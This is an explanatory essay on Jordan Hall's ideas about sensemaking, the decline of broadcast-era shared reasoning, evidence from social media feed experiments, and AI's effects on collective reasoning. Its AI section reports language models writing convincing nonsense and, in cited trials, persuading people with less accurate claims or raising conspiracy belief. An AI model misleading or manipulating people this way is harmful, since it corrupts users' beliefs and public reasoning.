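# Jordan Hall on sensemaking, information technology and collective reasoning

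## Who is Jordan Hall, and what does he mean by sensemaking?

Jordan Hall is an American technology entrepreneur who writes and speaks about how societies think. He co-founded DivX, a digital video company, and Neurohacker Collective, which sells supplements meant to improve mental performance. He also served as a trustee of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems in New Mexico. According to his biography on The Jim Rutt Show, he spent a few years at Harvard Law School, where he studied how technology and civilization shape each other. With Jim Rutt, the podcast's host and a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, he helped found Game B, a loose movement seeking a cooperative successor to the present social order. Some of his older work appears under his former name, Jordan Greenhall. His views are spread over essays and many long podcast conversations. Life is Festival's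 *Finding Sovereignty in a Mad World* singles out two of the essays, "Situational Assessment" (2017) and "On Sovereignty". In the conversations, he often works out ideas aloud. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 8*, from August 2019, he warns listeners that most of what he is about to say is rough at best and a good part of it probably wrong.

### Weick's word and Hall's use of it

Karl Weick, an American organizational theorist, brought the term "sensemaking" into the study of organizations in the 1970s. He meant the process by which people give meaning to their shared experiences. While events are still unfolding, people act, look back at what they have done, and settle on an explanation plausible enough to let them continue. Plausibility matters more than accuracy because a crew or a company can rarely wait for an accurate account. One of Weick's best-known cases is the 1949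 Mann Gulch fire in Montana, where unexpected winds spread a wildfire over 3,000 acres in ten minutes and thirteen firefighters died. Weick interpreted the disaster as a collapse of sensemaking. The fire no longer fit any of the men's assumptions, and they lost their grasp of what was happening and what to do.

Scholars still disagree about what counts as sensemaking. In 2014, Maitlis and Christianson defined it as a process that starts when events violate people's expectations. In their account, people then pick out cues and build a shared interpretation through rounds of interpreting and acting. The organization theorists Sandberg and Tsoukas object that this definition covers only deliberate episodes and misses the sensemaking that occurs throughout ordinary activity.

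Hall uses the word in a way Weick would probably recognize, but he sets a higher standard for it. He means turning what a person perceives into an understanding good enough to act on. When he returned to The Jim Rutt Show in November 2019, he treated making sense of the world and making effective choices as parts of one capacity, so that whatever damages the first damages the second. A story must therefore do more than let people carry on; it must leave them better able to deal with what happens next. Weick's sensemaking was already social, but Hall extends it to groups far larger than a fire crew, up to whole societies. He also argues that the quality of a group's understanding depends on the personal capacities of its members, and he uses most of his vocabulary to explain that claim.

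Rutt said that sensemaking matters little until somebody acts on it, and asked Hall how people get from sensemaking to action. Hall declined to answer and referred listeners to his associate Forrest Landry, who he thought would explain it far better.

### Thinking, sovereignty and coherence

Hall distinguishes two modes of mind. In habit mode, a person follows a routine they have already mastered, which is quick and takes little effort. An experienced driver, for example, can steer while holding a conversation. In seeking mode, a person keeps their attention broad, like a hunter tracking an animal who cannot know in advance which faint sign will matter. A healthy mind needs both and moves between them, because routine work such as doing the accounts would suffer if a person stopped to contemplate the nature of number.

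"On Thinking and Simulated Thinking" describes simulated thinking as what happens when habit mode takes over nearly everything and the person mistakes it for all of thought. Hall argues that around third or fourth grade, children work out that school rewards quick, correct answers rather than understanding. They build up a stock of ready responses that eventually covers almost any turn a conversation can take, and producing these responses feels like thinking. In an unfamiliar situation, Hall considers this worse than plain habit, which gives way to seeking more easily.

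Simulated thinking works as long as a person's rewards come from other people. In Hall's example from *Game of Thrones*, a courtier in the capital can do very well by it, while in the far north winter kills anyone who tries it. Rutt gave a corporate example. By his account, Hechinger, a home-improvement chain with 120 stores in and around Washington, watched Home Depot and Lowe's come closer for twenty years, improved nothing, and went bankrupt within a year of Home Depot's arrival. This is weak evidence, because Rutt started from the outcome and acknowledged that he could only assume the thinking behind it. Hechinger's managers could have thought hard for twenty years and still gone bankrupt if the chain had higher costs or heavier debts than its rivals.

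Hall told Rutt that sovereignty is a person's fullest capacity to respond consciously and effectively across a growing range of situations. It partly involves holding off interpretation. A skilled desert hunter who finds himself in a jungle does not know whether a rustle comes from a pig he could eat or a dangerous cat, so he listens before he decides what he has heard. Sovereignty also involves being curious about unpleasant experience, which means staying with discomfort long enough to learn what it indicates instead of avoiding it, numbing it or fighting its cause. Hall also wants people to choose by what they themselves care about, but he finds that many follow an ideology, replacing their own values with somebody else's. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, who often joins Hall in these conversations, restates the idea in Voices with Vervaeke's *The Future of Governance Part 2*. He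 says sovereign individuals prize their own agency and deliberately develop it as the best ongoing preparation for a world that keeps surprising them.

Coherence is the corresponding idea for groups, though Hall also uses the word for a single person whose values and conduct fit together. In a coherent group, distinct people form a whole that can do more than its members could separately. Belonging to the group also increases each member's autonomy, which in turn makes them better at combining with others. Rutt said the word made him think of a cult, where everybody believes the same thing. Hall's definition excludes cults, largely because it requires membership to increase autonomy.

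Hall illustrates this with the division of labour. Doctors and farmers learn different skills from their work, and also different habits of mind and different ideas of what counts as knowing something. Such differences often split people into camps. A coherent group can act together while keeping its specialists and their differences, and Hall suspects that this ability made humans so successful.

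It follows that no procedure can make up for a lack of sovereignty in a group's members. Hall told Rutt that people below a certain level of sovereignty are very unlikely to be able to take part. Size is also a problem, because Hall thinks human biology supports coherence only up to about 150 people, the limit that the anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed for stable face-to-face groups. Hall called getting past that number the hard problem of Game B, and he conceded that his circle did not have even a vaguely good approach to it. This is a large gap, since his complaint is about whole societies.

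### From understanding to action

Hall's better answer to Rutt's question about action comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist. Boyd described action as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually shortened to OODA. Orienting is working out what the observations mean and which options they open up. Acting changes the situation, and observing begins again. In No Way Out's *The Transcendent OODA Loop*, a July 2026 interview, Hall recalled finding Boyd's briefing slides about 25 years earlier and reading several commentaries. He and the host, Brian Rivera, reject the popular version, in which the four parts follow one another like items on a checklist.

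Hall uses the loop partly as a diagnostic. An organization with plenty of sensors and no capacity to process what they pick up has a bottleneck at orientation, and buying more sensors will not help it. A Spitfire pilot who meets an F-18 fails earlier still: he is likely to be dead before he has observed anything. (Hall also builds an argument about the future of AI on the loop.)

Hall takes a distinction between complicated and complex problems from the management theorist Dave Snowden. A complicated problem, such as filling in a tax return, may have many parts, but the set is finite and someone can write rules for dealing with it. A complex problem has no such boundary, and Hall holds that it can't be handled by following set rules, even in principle. People have to use heuristics, rough guides such as the Marine Corps maxims that Rivera quoted: take the high ground, stay in contact, keep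 moving. They also need to be able to pick the right heuristic quickly. Simulated thinking seems to be a failure to respect this distinction, because the person has learned answers to a closed set of questions and keeps giving them when the questions are no longer limited to that set.

Hall's most practical example, in the same interview, is a firm that makes drone wire harnesses, the bundles of cable and connectors that carry power and signals around the aircraft. He advises it to use AI to tighten purchasing, specifications and logistics, which are complicated problems. The rest of his advice concerns sensemaking. Hall thought he had recently seen someone introduce a way to make harnesses about twice as efficiently, which would make every other producer obsolete unless it caught up. He only sketches how the firm should respond to such a threat, but in enough detail to show where things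 can go wrong.

The firm has to notice the new method. It will tend to watch the competitors it knows, but Hall warns that the competitor that matters may come from a neighbouring industry or be a startup nobody in the trade has heard of, so even complete information about known rivals would not protect the firm.

Then somebody has to judge which signals matter, which gets harder as the search widens. Automated monitoring can turn up far more novelties than managers can follow, and managers who have spent their careers competing on delivery times may dismiss a new production method as a curiosity. The opposite error, which Hall does not discuss, is also expensive. A firm can retool for a process that works in a demonstration but fails in mass production.

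A firm that reads its situation correctly must still decide whether to copy the method, license it, or move to products where the method gives no advantage. Each option probably means writing off machinery or skills the firm has paid for, so even people who understand their position may put off the choice. The firm must then reorganize in time. Hall reckons that a product that meets the market's needs now may fall short on function or price in a year or two. A company that needs three years to change its production line can lose even if it gets everything else right. If it does change and customers keep leaving, it has misread what they wanted and must go back to orienting.

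### Hall and Daniel Schmachtenberger

Many people come to these ideas through Daniel Schmachtenberger, a fellow Game B thinker whose talk "The War on Sensemaking" is often linked with Hall. It is easy to credit either man with the other's work. Jenny Stefanotti, host of the podcast Denizen, opened an episode on Game B by mentioning Schmachtenberger, whose work she expected many listeners to know, and then introduced Hall and Rutt as founders of the movement. Rebel Wisdom, a media channel that did much to spread the vocabulary, released a film in which Hall, Schmachtenberger and the writer Jamie Wheal discuss collective intelligence, sensemaking and coherence. Hall used "war on sense-making" as his own term in the November 2019 interview, so we can't tell from the phrase which man an idea came from.

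Schmachtenberger and Hall differ in emphasis. Schmachtenberger's talk is mainly about the information environment, and about how companies, governments and media exploit a distracted public. It rests on an argument that rivals take steps they know to be reckless because they expect others to take them first, and that a game of this kind eventually destroys itself. Hall uses this argument constantly and credits his friend Daniel with its key terms. Hall's more distinctive contribution seems to be his account of what a person or group must be like to make sense of anything, which uses the concepts of simulated thinking, sovereignty and coherence. But Schmachtenberger also urges people to train their discernment, and Hall has his own theory of the media, which includes the expert-led order of the broadcast age that he calls the Blue Church. Schmachtenberger later became a founding member of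 the Consilience Project, which Lex Fridman Podcast's *Daniel Schmachtenberger* describes as an effort to improve public sensemaking and dialogue.

### The missing measure

The main weakness of Hall's concept is that he offers no way to tell good sensemaking from bad before the results are known. The tests he mentions on No Way Out are contact with reality, mathematical proof, and doing better than everybody else, which he regards as the most anyone can hope for in a complex situation. Very few questions can be settled by proof, and contact with reality may come years too late to be useful. People can also do better than their rivals because of luck, money or a head start, and a society trying to understand an epidemic has no obvious rival.

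In 2019 Hall also pointed to an inner sense of fit, like the feeling people get when they hold a pistol the wrong way round. This sense works for a pistol, where feedback is immediate, but it is a poor guide to monetary policy. Hall's own account of simulated thinking also counts against relying on it, because people who are simulating thinking believe they are thinking. Without some outside check, anyone can blame any failure on bad sensemaking after the fact, as Rutt did with Hechinger.

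Several observations could substitute for a measure. For example, members of a group can write down forecasts as probabilities and score them afterwards. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone with no idea could answer 50% every time and score 0.25, so a group that averages above 0.25 has done worse than someone guessing this way.

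The harness maker could record when a rival method first appeared in public, when anyone at the firm noted it, when management decided, and when the production line changed. The right fix depends on where the long delays occur. The firm should also count false alarms, or it will reward whoever raises the most alarms.

Coherence is harder to test, but Hall's definition suggests a way. A group could collect each member's estimate privately before a discussion, then compare those estimates with the one it agrees on afterwards. If the joint estimate is regularly closer to the truth than the typical member's, the group is adding something. If the private estimates drift month by month towards the leader's opinion without becoming more accurate, the members are probably losing their autonomy, even if they feel coherent.

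## Why does he say collective reasoning is breaking down, and what part do media and feeds play?

Hall believes that American society once reasoned together, in a limited way, and that television made this possible. He set out the argument in "Understanding the Blue Church", an essay he published on Medium in 2017 as Jordan Greenhall. The Blue Church is his name for the system through which mass media and accredited experts gave the public a shared view. He argues that the internet is dismantling this system before anything adequate has replaced it.

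### The Blue Church

Hall's argument starts from the premise that human society cannot function "without a regulatory structure adequate to its level of complexity". Max Borders, a libertarian writer, quotes this line in his summary of the essay, FEE's *How the Centralized Media Lost Its Power over the People* (2018). Meeting that requirement became harder in the twentieth century. People left farms for industrial cities, and science moved from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* to the structure of DNA in under a hundred years. No one person could follow all these changes, but the country still had to make decisions about them.

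Around 2017, Hall told Big Think, an online video and ideas outlet, that when there were three television networks, three anchors addressed the whole population and nobody could answer them. He said a university lecture with 500 students works the same way. He thinks this matters because children who spend years only receiving information keep that habit as adults.

Experts supplied the content. Hall calls this the Encyclopaedia Britannica model, or the Walter Cronkite model, after the CBS news anchor. In this model, society selects certain people as authorities, who discuss a question among themselves in universities and think tanks and then state what everyone should think about it. Broadcasters pass on their answer, and the public rallies around it and moves forward.

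Social pressure made people conform. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Jordan Greenhall on media and society*, highlighted Hall's passage on "good opinion", the views that mark someone as a member of the group. People who hold and express these views benefit socially, and those who don't can be ruined. This looks like simulated thinking on a national scale, since a person can repeat an approved opinion for decades without ever having worked it out. Hundreds of millions of people end up agreeing, but they think less independently.

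Hall thinks the Blue Church evolved rather than being designed, and by "control" he means whatever lets a large population decide and act together. He thinks it became closely tied to the Democratic establishment over half a century. He says it began in the early 1900s, had an outsized influence by the early 1950s and peaked some time after that.

The internet then replaced the one-way channel with one where almost anyone can speak and audiences can answer back. Hall told Big Think that people who grew up online recognize an attempt to manipulate their emotions and swarm around it until it fails, as they did with Pepsi. He explains the 2016 election similarly. In Borders's summary, Hillary Clinton had the support of the old media, which her opponents beat with a digital insurgency that Hall calls the Red Religion.

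Hall's account does not distinguish between viewers' inability to answer back under the old system and the very small number of channels they had. Fox News, launched in 1996, is as one-way as CBS was in Cronkite's day, yet it helped divide the national audience. So the shortage of channels probably did more to produce agreement than the one-way signal did, and cable television was already ending that shortage before most Americans went online.

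Readers of Kling's blog raised other objections. One found the essay provocative but short on data and examples. Another pointed to Sean Hannity and the conservative Sinclair stations as evidence of a Red Church with its own media. A third thought Hall had merely rediscovered the "Cathedral", the blogger Mencius Moldbug's name for the combined influence of universities and the press. The broad idea also appears in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *News Media, Social Media, and Collective Intelligence*, which contrasts Cronkite's nightly sign-off, "That's the way it is", with today's millions of dissenting voices, and draws on the analyst Martin Gurri rather than Hall.

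### What Hall expects after broadcasting

During the pandemic, Hall told Radio evolve, a German programme, about a form of collective sensemaking that might succeed the old one. According to the programme's summary, he sees a networked form emerging, in which people pool data and awareness across the boundaries of the old institutions, but it is still in its infancy and riddled with "dangerous childhood diseases". The metaphor is convenient for him because he can use it to treat every failure of online discussion as temporary. He would need to name some sign of growth, such as online groups getting better at correcting their own errors, for anyone to distinguish an immature system from one that does not work.

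By July 2026, Hall was describing the breakdown over a much longer period. On No Way Out, he said that as the marginal cost of information and computation (the cost of one more unit) falls towards zero, most of the premises of a society based on books no longer hold. He compared the present with the end of the Middle Ages, which had lasted a thousand years and fell apart within a century or two of the printing press. In his 2017 account, the institutions at risk were mainly those of the television age, but he now included everything inherited from about 500 years of print.

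The reasoning is presumably that universities, newspapers and professions owe part of their authority to the expense of storing and copying knowledge. That expense has fallen sharply, but checking whether a statement is true can still take a laboratory or months of reporting, so cheap information could make trustworthy institutions more valuable. Hall also warned in the same interview that the past is a poor guide to a truly new situation, which counts against his own comparison with printing.

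### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks what each user sees. On a typical social media feed, it gathers candidate posts and estimates how likely the user is to respond to each one in various ways. It then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results for each post. The post with the highest total goes first.

Suppose a platform gives a post 1 point for each like, 5 for each repost and 10 for each reply. These numbers are invented, but platforms usually score posts this way.

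| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the other party | 5% | 2% | 4% | 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.55 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 12% | 0% | 2% | 0.12 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.32 |
| Report on the city budget | 6% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.16 |

The insult comes first because people are likely to reply to it, and the formula gives an angry reply the same 10 points as a friendly one. If the platform counted only likes, the photo would come first and the insult last. Neither ranking accounts for accuracy unless the company adds it. The platform then uses the user's response in later predictions, so someone who argues with one insult may well see more.

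Hall appears to have said little about attention-seeking feeds. In the 2017 interview he called the internet "characteristically symmetrical", granting only that some people have bigger audiences than others and adding that nothing in the structure locks this in. In July 2026 he cited Facebook as an example of a winner-take-all market, where one company ends up with nearly everything. He also described how the food industry isolates the sweetness of an apple and sells far too much of it. That argument would apply easily to a feed tuned for replies, but Hall made it about food. The detailed case against attention-seeking feeds that circulates among his listeners comes mostly from Schmachtenberger and Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google.

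Hall's history of media does not fully account for algorithmic feeds. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes three ways posts spread: by subscription, through a network and by algorithm. Hall's description of the internet as symmetrical fits the first two, where people see what they have signed up for or what their contacts pass along. On an algorithmic feed, anyone can still publish, but one company's software decides what millions of people see. This brings back some of the asymmetry of older media, but people no longer all receive the same message.

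### Did feeds cause the damage?

The largest body of evidence comes from the 2020 US election, when Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the echo chamber idea, that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. For three months, they ranked posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a random subset of their 23,377 participants. Such posts made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

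Their attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues looked at eight outcomes, including belief in false claims and affective polarization (hostility towards the other party). They could rule out any effect above 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 55th. One reason may be that only about 7% of what the median user saw in their Facebook feed was political. People also partly offset the treatment by responding at a higher rate to the like-minded posts they still saw.

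In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' ranked feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content, so Facebook's ranking had apparently been limiting such content. On Facebook, the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds while uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. After three months, polarization and political knowledge had not changed significantly. In a companion experiment, which Iyer also describes, the same team hid all reshared posts and found no significant difference in polarization or trust in the media.

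These results have limits. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the control group probably saw less misinformation than usual. More importantly, all the experiments took something away from people who had used the platforms for years.

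An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, shows why that could matter. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. They worked without the company's cooperation and reported the results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). Switching users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and made them 7.4 percentage points more likely to dislike Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching users the other way had no comparable effect.

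Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain the difference. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. A study that only switches feeds off would miss this influence, so the null results from Meta's platforms don't rule out earlier harm from the feeds. However, the effect appeared in an unusual group of about 1,200 people who had rejected X's default setting, and even they did not become more hostile to the other party. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deep political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

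Hostility did change when researchers targeted hostile posts directly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week either moved flagged posts down or added more of them.

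People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with 3 and 3.6 years of the American trend in feelings towards the other party. The comparison makes a small effect sound large, since that trend is only about 0.7 degrees a year. The researchers took the final measurement the day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Differences in anger and sadness were clear while people were scrolling but no longer showed up in that survey.

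They also found that flagged posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. This complicates the explanation in the table above, where the insult wins because it provokes replies. But political posts in general drew more engagement than non-political ones, so ranking by engagement may still spread hostility by showing people more politics.

On this evidence, feeds can change some opinions, and more hostile feeds can change how people feel about their opponents. Nobody has shown that feeds caused a general breakdown in reasoning. These experiments could hardly have shown it, because they measured what individuals believed and felt. None tested whether a different feed helped a group reach a better answer to a problem.

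### Was shared reasoning better before?

If Hall is right, the decades when three networks dominated American television should look better than what followed. Trust in government fits that expectation poorly. In surveys compiled by the Pew Research Center, 77% of Americans in 1964 trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. By the end of 1974, after Vietnam and Watergate, that share had fallen to 36%. The networks were at the height of their power during those years, and the public internet was still far off.

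The decline in trust in the media fits his account better. Gallup found that 72% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 1976, 53% in 1997 and 28% in 2025. But much of the decline came before most Americans were online.

Trends in conspiracy belief give him less support. In 1976, Gallup found that 81% of Americans thought more than one person was involved in killing President Kennedy, contrary to the official finding of a lone gunman. In 2023 the figure was 65%. In 2022, Joseph Uscinski and colleagues tracked American belief in 46 conspiracy theories, some over half a century, and belief in six theories in six European countries. They found no systematic increase. The Kennedy figures also suggest that the Blue Church had less influence on private belief than Hall implies. One of Kling's readers made a similar point, that the system seems to govern which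 opinions people profess in public and may not have much effect on what they privately believe.

Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared polarization, measured as hostility between parties, in twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. It rose fastest in the United States, rose more slowly in five others and fell in six. Internet use grew in all twelve, so the internet alone can't explain the American rise.

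None of these series measures the quality of reasoning, and people can agree on something false. Borders opens his account with Carl Bernstein's 1977 report that more than 400 American journalists had secretly done work for the CIA. People who trusted the news less after reading that were arguably making better sense of their situation. Hall has a reasonable case that Americans once had more of their news in common and trusted its sources more, but there is no comparable evidence for the further claim that they reasoned better together.

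### What experiments on individuals can miss

Hall's best reply is that a medium changes a whole society, and an experiment on individuals can't detect that. Politicians write speeches with the feed in mind, and journalists pick up stories from it. Someone who deletes every app still votes in elections and talks to colleagues whom the feeds have shaped.

The point holds up mathematically. Suppose a person's hostility is a + bx + cX, where x is that person's own exposure to feeds, X is the average exposure in the country, and a is everything else. A researcher who takes feeds away from a few thousand people changes x for them but not X. Comparing them with a control group reveals b, but the cX term cancels out. If b is 1 and c is 10, the researcher measures an effect of 1, although taking feeds away from everybody would have an effect of 11. Nyhan and colleagues concede a related limit, that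 their design cannot capture effects that build up over years.

But the reply shows only that Hall's claim could be true. The equation also holds if c is zero, or negative because networks help a society catch its own mistakes. To find out whether Hall is right, researchers have to compare whole populations that adopted a technology at different times.

In a 2021 paper, Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied the spread of 3G mobile internet using surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries. Approval of government fell where coverage grew, and it fell further where the state censored traditional media. This is good evidence for one step in Hall's argument, that authorities who depend on a controlled channel lose standing when people get another one. It is much weaker support for his claim of a breakdown, because people in regions with 3G also became more aware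 of corruption when real scandals came to light. At least part of the approval their governments lost had therefore depended on people not knowing about the corruption.

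## What does he think AI does to collective reasoning?

Television and the internet changed who could speak to whom. With AI, people can no longer assume that a speaker is a person, and Hall thinks the damage goes well beyond that. Criminals can use AI to deceive people cheaply. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also mislead people when nobody intends to, because they write fluently about things they get wrong. And AI helps its developers build better AI, which speeds up all of society and gives power to those closest to the process. In February 2025 Hall expected this acceleration to destroy community life unless people found another way to govern AI. By July 2026 he had become an optimist, although he still thought the concentration of power was the biggest risk.

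### Cheap deception

In a February 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Jordan Hall on AI, the Commons, and the Church*, Hall said people were entering a period of extremely high information risk. He mentioned phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), AI callers posing as people, and the growing ease of combining data sets. He spent only a few sentences on the problem before proposing a personal AI that would screen its owner's calls.

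As an invented example, suppose one tailored message in a thousand earns a fraudster $500, so each message earns 50 cents on average. The fraud loses money if a person has to research and write every message at a cost of $5. But if software does this for one cent, the fraudster makes 49 cents a message and has a strong incentive to send millions.

Wayne Horkan's *The Great Transition… or the Great Integration?* (2026), a reply to one of Hall's later essays, extends the danger from individuals to groups. Horkan, who often writes about cybersecurity, expects attackers to simulate members of a community, fake agreement and impersonate the people others trust most. This harms collective reasoning more than a stolen password does. A town has good evidence of a problem if twenty residents separately report that the tap water smells odd, but if one operator runs all twenty accounts, it has only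 a single report, which may be invented. Neither Hall nor Horkan gives figures for how often this happens.

### Convincing nonsense

AI can also mislead people with no fraudster involved. On No Way Out in July 2026, Hall called language models "world-class bullshitters". He said a user who can't tell good output from bad may follow a model for weeks or months, because each brilliant-looking answer feels like progress, and only discover that the work is worthless when they try to use it. He said some people put hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars into business plans that were nonsense from the start.

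Hall attributes this to a lack of grounding, the connection to reality that lets people check statements. Language models learn from text that makes sense because people who live in the world wrote it, so the models' own connection to reality is second-hand. Hall expects developers to narrow the gap with world models, which learn how physical surroundings behave, and with agents that can act on their own.

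Until then, he thinks AI will divide its users, with senior engineers who can spot nonsense gaining enormous leverage while junior ones feel like superheroes and produce rubbish. Hall used himself as an example, saying he had known almost no advanced mathematics two months earlier and kept running into nonsense for the first month of a new project. He then learned enough to check the AI's output, and he now considers his work decent but not yet great. This is only his own assessment, and it has the same problem as his account of simulated thinking, because someone fooled by fluent mathematics would also report progress.

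Hall's example of the two engineers suggests that the danger is limited to people who lack the skill to check, but people who have the skill are also at risk if they don't use it. Most voters could confirm a registration deadline with their local election office in a few minutes, yet many people presumably ask a chatbot to avoid looking something up.

Mathematics shows how much outside checking can achieve. A person or a model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. An invalid proof fails the check however well written it is, so readers don't have to trust the model's fluency or be able to follow every step themselves.

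Hall recommends learning mathematics with AI partly because proof separates truth from nonsense. But Lean can only confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises. People still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they care about. Nobody has a comparable program for deciding whether a mayor took a bribe or a school reform worked, and much of a society's reasoning is about questions like these.

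### What AI does to people's beliefs

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well language models change political opinions in three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain. They published the results in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Nineteen models discussed 707 political issues with the participants, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect.

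The most effective way to persuade people was to fill the conversation with factual claims. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A campaign that optimizes a chatbot to persuade may therefore spread more falsehoods, even if it never instructs the chatbot to make false claims.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. A model then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true.

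In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and different colleagues later had a model argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the developer's ordinary safeguards made little difference. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories.

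On the evidence of these trials, the companies and campaigns that instruct the models bear more responsibility than Hall gives them when he tells users to get better at spotting nonsense. The trials share a limit with the feed experiments, because each participant talked to a model alone. If everyone in a town consulted the same chatbot, they might correct a shared error quickly or all pick up the same new one, and individual conversations can't show which would happen.

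### An output that becomes an input

Hall thinks acceleration sets AI apart from other dangerous technologies. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that he, Daniel Schmachtenberger and Forrest Landry had separated catastrophic risks from existential ones, and that very few technologies belonged in the second group. AI helps people make stronger AI, whereas "forever chemicals", the long-lasting pollutants associated with products such as Teflon, may do great harm but don't help anyone make stronger chemicals.

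This loop can start long before AI can design its own successor. In Hall's example, AI makes a software developer three times as productive, so 3,000 hours of work takes 1,000. People use some of the time saved to improve AI, and the next version makes developers ten times as productive. The loop keeps going because a developer with a basic subscription loses work to a rival with the expensive one, upgrades to survive, and so helps pay for the next model.

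On No Way Out, Hall compared the outcome to simple addition competing with compound interest, where after a year one farmer has ten sheaves of wheat and the other has a thousand. He also stressed that someone with a strong model gains ability in nearly every field at once, whereas a specialist has given up other fields to master one. He thinks an advantage that large would let its holders dictate terms to everyone else, as the British did in Polynesia. He granted that nobody knows whether the compounding has a limit.

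How far the leaders pull ahead also depends on how easily others can copy them. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every six months. A rival who improves by a fixed amount every six months falls ever further behind, but one who copies each advance six months late always has half the leader's capability. In 2025 Hall said that discovering something takes a great deal of computing, but that others can then reproduce it for a thousandth of the cost or less. He added that friends of his were running the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on their own computer. He used this to argue that personal AI was practical, but cheap copying also weakens his forecast of concentrated power. Half the leader's capability might still be too little, though, in a war or a market with only one winner.

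### From rivalry to entropy

In his 2025 forecast, Hall described what he expected if states and markets alone managed AI. Development would start under the influence of Moloch, his name for rivalry that traps all competitors, and Mammon, his name for profit-seeking cut off from other values. His example of Moloch was the argument that the United States had to invest $500 billion in AI or China would win. Chinese officials can reason the same way, and then both countries race even if both would prefer to go slowly. His example of Mammon was the pressure to buy a better AI subscription.

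Hall expected power then to gather among the people closest to the feedback loop, such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run leading AI companies. Everyone else would lose power in proportion to their distance from this group. If one programmer's tools multiplied output a hundredfold and another's only threefold, the second would keep a small niche at best, and only for a while.

The people still competing have to drop whatever slows them down. Hall said the system in effect worships the feedback between intelligence and power, so every other value lasts only while it serves that one. Rutt compared the result to feudalism, with lords who control the resources and yeomen who can afford only weaker tools. Hall thought real feudalism had been better in one respect. A yeoman in the new order matters only as long as he is useful, whereas feudal lords and kings owed duties to those below them and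 answered to God, and people could at least recognize when a king had broken his oath.

Hall calls the last stage entropy, meaning the decay of community. His example starts with a coffee shop in a small town, run by a cheerful local woman who knows everybody's name. Neighbours talk there, and young people meet there and later marry and raise children in the town. He then turns to a Starbucks in Manhattan, where nobody knows anybody. The person at the counter asks for a name only to write it on the cup, probably wrongly, and the drink is a sugary slurry designed to bring the customer back. The business kept what it needed to make the sale and gradually lost everything else.

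Hall didn't explain what this has to do with reasoning. Presumably, people in the first shop, unlike those in the second, compare their accounts of local events with those of neighbours whose reliability they know. But chains replaced many local businesses well before modern AI, so the example mainly illustrates a general complaint about markets. Independent coffee shops also survive near branches of Starbucks, partly because some customers will pay for what the chain left out. Hall's forecast doesn't account for that demand. He expected oligarchy, a single empire and rule by AI all to end in entropy fairly quickly, but he gave no date or way to measure the decline.

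### The turn to optimism

In March 2026, Hall was the guest on *The AI Apocalypse is Here*, which the host of Deep Talks Theology Podcast called an "emergency" episode. Four months later, on No Way Out, he said his recent work on strategy had moved him from relative pessimism about AI to real optimism.

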